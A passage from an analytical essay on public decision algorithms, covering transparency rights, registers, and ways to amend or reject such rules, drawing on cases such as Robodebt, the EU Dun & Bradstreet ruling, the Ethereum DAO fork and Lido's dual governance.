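| The source code | Which records the software reads and how it combines its predictions | How much the model has learned to make of each record |
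| The weights and training data | Homelessness counts for half, and the model learned from county records | Which groups gain or lose |
| The results by group | Women get fewer top scores than before | Why she scored 6 |
| The reasons for her score | One more recorded shelter stay would have given her a 7 | Whether the rule is fair to everyone else |

Source code reveals most about programs like BOSCO, in which people wrote the rules. If the law exempts widowed pensioners from an income limit, a reader can look for the line of code that exempts them. At the Supreme Court hearing, Civio said that if it couldn't have all the code, it would settle for the part that makes the decision.

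A learned model is different because its rule comes from data, so reading the code isn't enough to predict its decisions. The code may do no more than multiply each fact about a person by a number set in training and add up the results. Suppose two counties run identical code on applicants' shelter nights and hospital stays. Training produces weights of 0.1 per night and 0.2 per stay in County A, and 0.02 and 0.5 in County B. An applicant with 20 nights and 1 stay would outscore one with 5 nights and 4 stays by 2.2 to 1.3 in County A, but lose by 0.9 to 2.1 in County B.

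People could inspect a simple weighted sum if its learned weights were published, but a large model can have millions of weights, and no single one means much. Readers also can't tell from the weights what the data left out. They need a description of the data to learn, for example, that Allegheny's mental health model counts only hospital stays that Medicaid paid for.

The training data are harder to make public than the code. Homeless people's records include jail bookings and psychiatric treatment, so a county can't put them online. It can let approved researchers use them under strict conditions, but that again leaves the public relying on specialists.

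Results by group may be the most useful thing to publish, because anyone can understand them. Nobody could have worked out from Allegheny County's new weight for homelessness that women would get a smaller share of the top scores, so the county had to run the model and count. But a gap between groups doesn't prove unfairness, because their needs may differ. Somebody also has to choose which groups to compare.

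An inspector also needs to know what the agency will do with the output. In 2019 an independent ethics committee that advised police in the West Midlands of England reviewed a tool for scoring offenders' risk. Jamie Grace was the committee's vice-chair, and he and Bamford report that the members' fundamental question was what the tool was really for. Members also wanted to know what would happen to people with high scores, which they couldn't have learned from the code.

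### The right to an explanation

EU law gives people the strongest claim to the reasons for decisions made about them. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk in an automated assessment. The agency then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

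A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need in order to understand her score. His or her list had four items:

- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to see scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Otherwise she couldn't check whether the agency had used the formula it gave her.

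In February 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell someone how much different personal data would have changed the result. For instance, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

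This is more useful to most people than a page of mathematics, and it could expose a mistake about her address. But it wouldn't tell her whether penalising people who move often is justified, or whether the agency applies the same rule to everyone. The expert's list would have helped more with the second question. An agency could reasonably give everyone the short explanation and also show the formula to those who want to check it.

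The ruling also limits trade secrecy. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, which Austrian law had done. This is a fair compromise for a commercial product, but the process is slow. The ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019. The right to an explanation also covers only decisions that are automated in the sense of the GDPR's Article 22, so an agency can owe less of an explanation if its staff really make the decisions.

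The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to go further. Before using a high-risk system, such as one that evaluates people for benefits or university places, a public body must assess the likely effects on fundamental rights and identify the groups affected. It must also register its use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of that assessment. People significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if an official made the final decision.

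The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus package became law and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, people will mostly have to rely on the GDPR and national law. The AI Act may never cover some of the programs described here, because its preamble excludes software that only applies rules written by people. That would seem to exclude BOSCO, and it would have excluded Robodebt's averaging rule.

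### French universities

France has had broader disclosure duties since its Digital Republic Law of 2016. An agency must tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them and, if they ask, explain the algorithm's main rules and how it weighted the factors in their case. Larger agencies must also publish the main rules online. The law treats source code as a government document that agencies must release in certain circumstances, although FSFE notes that French courts have sometimes blocked access.

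University admissions show what such duties can achieve and how a government can get round them. In 2016 a pupils' association obtained the code of Admission Post-Bac, the system that assigned school leavers to courses. The code confirmed that the software used a lottery to choose between some applicants for oversubscribed courses. The lottery became a political scandal the following year, and in 2018 the government replaced the system with Parcoursup.

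The government published Parcoursup's national code, but it mainly matches applicants to places using rankings that each course supplies. The contested choices had moved into those rankings, which some universities produced with their own algorithms. The law that created Parcoursup protected the secrecy of teachers' deliberations. When the students' union UNEF asked to see one university's algorithm, France's highest administrative court ruled in June 2019 that only applicants could ask, and only about the treatment of their own applications.

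In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld this secrecy, but it required every institution to publish its criteria after each admissions round and state how far it had used algorithms. Applicants can therefore learn the previous year's criteria, which helps them prepare, but a university can change its criteria before they apply.

### Public registers

Someone who doesn't know an algorithm exists can't ask for its code or an explanation. Public registers are meant to solve this problem. The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022, and it had roughly 1,000 entries by 2025. A typical entry describes what the software does, which agency uses it and how staff are involved.

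To judge the register's coverage, we need to know how many systems are in use as well as how many are registered. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about AI and found 433 systems, including experiments. About 5 per cent of them were in the register, and the organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using.

The United Kingdom has a similar scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. It became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, though more have followed. The British and Dutch figures aren't directly comparable, because the Dutch register also includes local authorities and many simple algorithms.

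There is little good evidence about who reads these registers. In Amsterdam, the benefit recipients and journalists who examined Smart Check had access to its developers and to versions of the model, which were better sources than the Dutch register. A reader could use the register's short entry to ask for more information, but couldn't tell from it whether the model was biased against women.

Registers are probably most useful to journalists, researchers and groups such as Civio, who know what to ask for next. Applicants are more likely to benefit from a sentence in their decision letter that tells them an algorithm was involved and how to get an explanation.

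### Does seeing a rule help to change it?

BOSCO is a discouraging example, because Civio won the right to the program's code in 2025 but reports that it still didn't have the code at the end of that year, more than three months after the judgment. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* explains that the organisation had already revealed significant errors in the program in 2019. Complaints such as the widow's had raised suspicions even earlier, and the specification gave outsiders something to compare with the law. For a program that applies written rules, a good specification and a set of test cases may therefore be almost as useful as the code. The code would still help Civio look for errors that nobody has complained about.

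Robodebt is a stronger warning against relying on inspection alone. Its central error was simple enough to explain on one page, and a tribunal member rejected the method in 2017. The government kept using the method for more than two years afterward, even though officials had received legal warnings before the scheme began.

Admission Post-Bac is the strongest evidence for the opposing view. Pupils had no right to alter the system, yet publicity about the lottery helped to end it. It isn't clear how much access to the code contributed, since applicants who lost the draw had reason to complain whether or not anyone read it. The simulations of LYFT also helped to defeat a rule, but the kidney network had published them as part of a consultation, and its committee was expected to respond to objections.

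These cases suggest that inspecting a rule leads to changes in it when many people find a reason to object and somebody in authority has to answer them. A published graph of winners and losers can show people that reason better than thousands of lines of code. The experiment by Lee and colleagues on dividing goods also suggested that people may care less about seeing a rule than about having some power over it.

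## Who may change the code, and what can people do who reject it?

Ashrafian wants people to have the power to change the algorithm that governs them, but he doesn't explain how they would do it.

### Bay's dilemma

Bay thinks this demand creates a dilemma for the proposal. Suppose the software applies Rawls's principles correctly. If people can edit it however they like, they may edit the principles out. They could avoid that by agreeing on every edit from behind a veil of ignorance, but then they could also write the contract itself that way and wouldn't need the AI.

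People could make bad edits, but any constitution that can be amended has the same weakness. Edits can also bring software closer to Rawls's principles. Ashrafian's own routing calculation minimises the average burden, for example, and a population could change it to put the worst-off first. Bay himself says that Rawls expected people who dislike some of the terms to work for change from inside their institutions, which they could not do if nobody could edit the contract.

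The objection that the AI is redundant is stronger, but it applies only to an AI that writes the terms. The committee that rewrote the US kidney rule spent a decade arguing over the terms, and it still needed software to rank tens of thousands of patients whenever a kidney became available. People could agree on terms behind a veil of ignorance and leave the ranking to a program. Bay accepts software that assists human negotiators, so he could probably accept this too.

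This solution works only if the terms are precise. If people agree only to "help the worst-off", a programmer still has to decide how many people count as the worst-off. In the two-route example, that choice determined how many people took the worse route, so the programmer would have written the part of the contract that decided the outcome.

Changing a rule behind a veil of ignorance is also harder than writing one, because people already know how the current rule treats them. A delay can help. If a new kidney rule starts in 15 years, most healthy voters can't tell whether they will need a kidney by then. But Clive Grawe's daughters, who have inherited his disease, can make a good guess, and patients who need a better rule now would have to wait.

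### What counts as an amendment?

An amendment is a change to the rule that the software applies. Deleting a wrong jail record from one applicant's file is a correction, but changing how many points a jail booking adds is an amendment. By this definition, agencies and their suppliers can amend their rules in several ways without a vote:

| Change | Example | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Allegheny gave homelessness half of its housing score | An internal team |
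| New cut-offs | San Francisco moved the qualifying range for young adults | The city's homelessness department |
| Retraining | The British liver score got new statistical estimates in 2022 | The transplant authority |
| Changed data | A health insurer covers fewer people, so their hospital stays disappear from the records | An organisation that may not know the score exists |
| Supplier's update | A company replaces the language model that an agency uses to value extra years of life | The company |

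The last two are easy to miss because nobody at the agency has to do anything. Language models differ widely in the value they assign to an extra year, so a routine upgrade could change an agency's priorities overnight.

An agency could catch all of these by running the old and new versions on the same applicants and counting how many people gain or lose a place. Suppose 2,000 households are competing for 800 homes, and any change that makes more than 20 of them lose a place requires a vote. Ten updates that each displace 15 households would all avoid a vote, but together they could displace 150. The agency should therefore compare each update with the last version that people approved, rather than with the previous update.

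It should also check who the 15 are. If they all have the same illness, the change may matter more than one that moves 50 unrelated households. Urgent repairs need an exception, since an agency that finds a serious error can't wait for a vote. But the repair could lapse after a few weeks unless somebody with authority approves it.

### Capture and paralysis

Any amendment procedure risks capture, in which a small group changes a rule for its own benefit, and paralysis, in which nobody can change a rule that most people want changed. Reducing one risk often increases the other.

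The table below is for an assembly of 100 members, including a bloc of 20 who always vote together. In the middle column, the bloc wants a change, and each of the other 80 members is equally likely to vote for or against it. In the last column, the bloc opposes a change, and each of the others has an 80 per cent chance of supporting it.

| Votes needed | Chance that the bloc gets its change | Chance that the others get theirs |
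|---|---|---|
| 51 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 67 | 7% | 25% |
| 88 (Wicksell's seven-eighths) | Almost 0% | 0% |

A simple majority requirement lets the bloc win almost every time other people have no strong view. A two-thirds requirement stops that but usually lets the bloc protect a rule that most members want to replace. It also favors whoever wrote the first version. If Allegheny now required two-thirds of an assembly to change its weights, it would entrench the ones an internal team chose.

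An expiry date limits how long a captured rule can last, and it forces a decision even if nobody has the energy to campaign for one. Its effect on paralysis depends on what happens if the deadline passes without agreement. If the old rule continues, the deadline has little effect. If the agency is left with no rule, any group that can block a decision can threaten the others with chaos.

A fixed core puts some terms beyond any vote. This protects minorities well if the core is right, but it also preserves mistakes. If the old US kidney rule had placed tissue matching in a fixed core, patients would have been stuck with it even after better drugs made it less important.

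People can also get around a fixed core without editing it. *Vitalik Buterin* (Golstein, 2017) recounts an example from Ethereum's founder. Bitcoin's code caps the supply at 21 million coins, but developers could in effect multiply the supply without changing the cap, by requiring every transaction to pass through a second, nearly identical coin. Similarly, a county could keep homelessness at half of its score but change how it defines homelessness.

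It therefore makes sense to use different procedures for changing different parts of a rule. Weights need frequent adjustment, and the next vote can undo a mistake, so it seems adequate to let a simple majority set them until an expiry date. Changing who may vote is more dangerous, because the people excluded can't vote to reverse it, so it should require a larger majority. A few provisions that no vote can change might guarantee everyone an appeal.

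### How Ethereum split in two

Communities that run on shared software have already had to make decisions like these. Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions copied across many computers. Its currency is ether, and it runs smart contracts, programs that move money automatically when certain conditions are met.

In April 2016 some Ethereum users launched The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), an investment fund governed by a computer program. DuPont (2017) estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 people invested about 12 million ether, some 14 per cent of the supply. On 17 June somebody exploited a flaw in the code and drained more than $50 million.

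Whether this was theft depended on which rules counted. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) describe the slogan "code is law", according to which someone who exploits software breaks no law. Most people who had lost money disagreed. The developers proposed a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's own rules that would move the ether into a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Computers that didn't adopt the new rules would continue on a separate blockchain.

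The website Carbonvote collected opinions by having people send an empty payment to one address for yes or another for no, as William Mougayar explained in a comment on AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016). The site weighted each vote by the sender's balance, so someone with $100 counted a hundred times as much as someone with $1. The fork won 87.28 per cent of the vote, according to *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019). But Golstein puts turnout at only 4.5 per cent, so the yes side made up about 3.9 per cent of the potential vote.

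Mougayar wished the fork had needed a two-thirds majority, but it would have passed anyway. A minimum turnout would have been the obstacle, and there was little time to meet one. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, announced the plan on 15 July, with the votes to be counted about a day later and the fork due on 20 or 21 July. He explained that a later change would become impractical.

The vote was not binding. According to Wilcke, it only set the default option in Geth, a program that many people used to run Ethereum. Roughly 85 per cent of miners, who added new transactions to the record, adopted the fork on 20 July. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, told people who wanted to stay on the old blockchain which setting to use. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) puts this minority at about 15 per cent of those involved in the decision. Their version, Ethereum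 Classic, still runs.

*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the episode as an emergency intervention by a small, influential group, which miners, exchanges and users then ratified by adopting it. That seems right. Fortune (2016) reported that developers had lobbied for the fork, and investors in The DAO had an obvious reason to vote for it, so the vote alone is poor evidence of consent. The adoption that followed is better evidence because refusing was easy. A dissenter could change one setting and keep the same ether on the unaltered record of transactions.

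Buterin later called such votes "loosely coupled", meaning that people still have to install the change themselves. In a "tightly coupled" system, the software applies the result automatically, and an objecting minority has to organise its own fork. Allegheny's score is tightly coupled, since new weights apply to every applicant as soon as the county adopts them, though there was no vote.

### Lido's right to delay and leave

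Lido, a service that runs on Ethereum, has a problem more like Allegheny's. People can earn a return by staking ether, which means locking it up to help secure the network. Lido does this for them and gives them a token called stETH in exchange. The stakers' money is at risk, but only holders of a different token, LDO, can vote on Lido's code.

Lido adopted "dual governance" in 2025 to give stakers some protection. It works like this:

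1. LDO holders approve a change, which then waits for three days, according to Lido's *LIP-28*. (Lido's *Dual Governance 101* says four.)
2. Stakers who object can lock their stETH in a special contract. Once it holds 1 per cent of all stETH, the change is on hold for at least five days. The delay grows with the amount locked, up to 45 days at 10 per cent. If it grows evenly, 5.5 per cent would bring a delay of 25 days.
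3. During the delay, LDO holders can cancel the change, and stakers can take back their tokens.
4. If at least 10 per cent is still locked when the delay ends, a "rage quit" begins. No change can take effect until the objectors' tokens have been converted back to ether.

The delay is long because withdrawals can be slow. Lido's *Dual Governance* explains that Ethereum handles all withdrawals of staked ether in one queue, so a large group may need weeks or months to leave. Without a delay, LDO holders could impose a harmful change while people were still waiting. Objectors' ether also stays locked for another 60 to 180 days after the exit, according to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*.

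The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* notes that only LDO holders can propose changes and vote for them. The "veto" in its title gives stakers only the right to delay a change and leave. LDO holders can proceed with the change once the objectors have left. During the cooldown after a delay, pending changes can take effect even if holders of more than 1 per cent of stETH still oppose them.

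The designers also worried about paralysis, so a committee of outsiders can push through blocked changes after a long deadlock. On a separate seven-person emergency committee, four members can declare an emergency, and five can then switch off dual governance. That power was due to expire on 20 June 2026, but Lido's *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed keeping it until June 2027, partly because AI tools were finding flaws in audited code at an increasing rate. The reason is sensible, but one can usually be found for extending an emergency power. At least the proposal had to go through dual governance, so stakers could have delayed it.

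There seem to be no reports of stakers reaching even the 1 per cent threshold. LDO holders' decisions were still taking effect in September 2026, when Bitcoinist's *Lido DAO Executes Vote 206 With New Staking Router Parameters* described a routine one. Lido says the mechanism can deter harmful changes without anyone triggering it. That may be true, but it could also have gone untriggered because stakers weren't paying attention.

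### Votes by holding and votes by person

In May 2025, 108 voters cast 50.92 million LDO in Lido's preliminary vote on dual governance, an average of about 470,000 tokens each. Stakers' power also depends on how much they hold. One person with 10 per cent of the stETH can start a rage quit, while 10,000 people who together own 0.9 per cent can't even cause a delay.

Giving more votes to people who hold more tokens is defensible for an investment, because someone with more money in the fund loses more if a decision is bad. It makes no sense for a housing queue, where the people with the most at stake own the least. Votes allocated this way can also be bought. In February 2022 one user of another organisation, Build Finance DAO, acquired enough tokens to control its votes. The user's first takeover proposal failed, but a second passed, and the user then issued more than a billion new tokens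 and liquidated the organisation's assets.

Some communities have tried to reduce the advantage of wealth. Under quadratic voting, which *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) describes, n votes cost n² tokens, so 100 tokens buy only 10 votes. But someone who spreads those tokens over 100 accounts can buy 100 votes, because a blockchain doesn't record that the accounts belong to one person. Todd raised a similar problem before the 2016 fork in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, when he asked how anyone could know that a poll wasn't rigged. Weighting votes by coins makes fake accounts useless, but it gives rich people more votes. A state can identify its residents, so it can count people instead of coins.

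### When leaving is not an option

Ethereum's dissenters could leave without taking anything from the majority because a digital record can be copied, unlike hospitals and kidneys. If a fifth of the people on the US kidney list rejected the rule and set up their own system with a fifth of the donors, their hardest-to-match patients could expect a compatible offer about once every 55 years, instead of once every 11.

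Housing is easier to divide. If a tenth of Allegheny's applicants preferred the old weights, the county could allocate 80 of its 800 homes using those weights. But people would tend to join whichever list ranked them higher, regardless of which they thought was fairer. The county would then have to decide how many homes to allocate through each list, which would reopen the original dispute.

Moving away is the other form of exit. A homeless woman who leaves Allegheny may lose her family's help and her place on the list, and the next county will probably score her too. Richer people can move more easily, so governments are more likely to heed their threats to leave. If Aipotue's central islanders could take their wealth to a neighbouring country, the government might drop any contract they disliked. A right to leave can therefore work much like a vote weighted by wealth.

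A state could still let objections delay a change, as Lido does, but count people instead of money. With 2,000 households on Allegheny's list, objections from 20 might postpone new weights for a month, and objections from 200 might force the county's elected government to vote on them. The delay would need a maximum length, as Lido's has, because each month of waiting harms the people a reform would help.

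Delaying changes doesn't help people harmed by a rule already in force, such as Robodebt's victims, who needed the rule amended. The number of objections needed to delay a change should therefore also be enough to force a vote on an existing rule.

It would also help if people could see every change. *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025) lists this as an advantage of DAOs, since modifications appear on the blockchain immediately. An agency could do the same without a blockchain by publishing a dated list of every version, with the number of people each change moved up or down.

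### What a rejection needs in order to work

People can reject a rule quickly only if another one is ready. England could drop its exam model within days partly because teachers' grades were already on file. Other agencies have three main options, each of which needs preparation:

| Fallback | What the agency must have ready | Who gains from forcing its use |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | Working copies of the code, the trained model and its data | People whom the old version favoured |
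| A lottery | An up-to-date list of eligible people | People near the bottom of the current ranking |
| Staff judgement | Trained staff and written criteria | People who are good at presenting their case |

None of these options is neutral, so the agency should choose one before a dispute starts, when fewer people know which would suit them. The right choice depends on what is being allocated. A lottery is tolerable for places at popular schools, but using one for livers could kill patients who have only days to live. Returning to the last approved version is often the least disruptive choice, unless that version is what people object to. The supplier may also have withdrawn that version, so the agency's contract should guarantee access to old ones.

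Staff judgement gets harder to restore the longer software does the work. A coordinator who has spent ten years referring people from the top of a ranked list may never have had to compare two families herself. Allegheny could have staff allocate one home in 50, or about 16 a year, without seeing the scores. That would be too few cases to measure bias reliably, but it would keep staff in practice and show how long the work takes.

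A rejection should also come with a date for a new decision. Parents in Boston stopped a new timetable, and the old one stayed in place despite its faults. If the fallback expires after, say, six months, people who benefit from it can't win by stalling. The next vote should be between specific rules, including any that opponents have drafted. "No algorithm" can be an option if its supporters write down how staff would choose and what that would cost, so that voters can compare it with the software.
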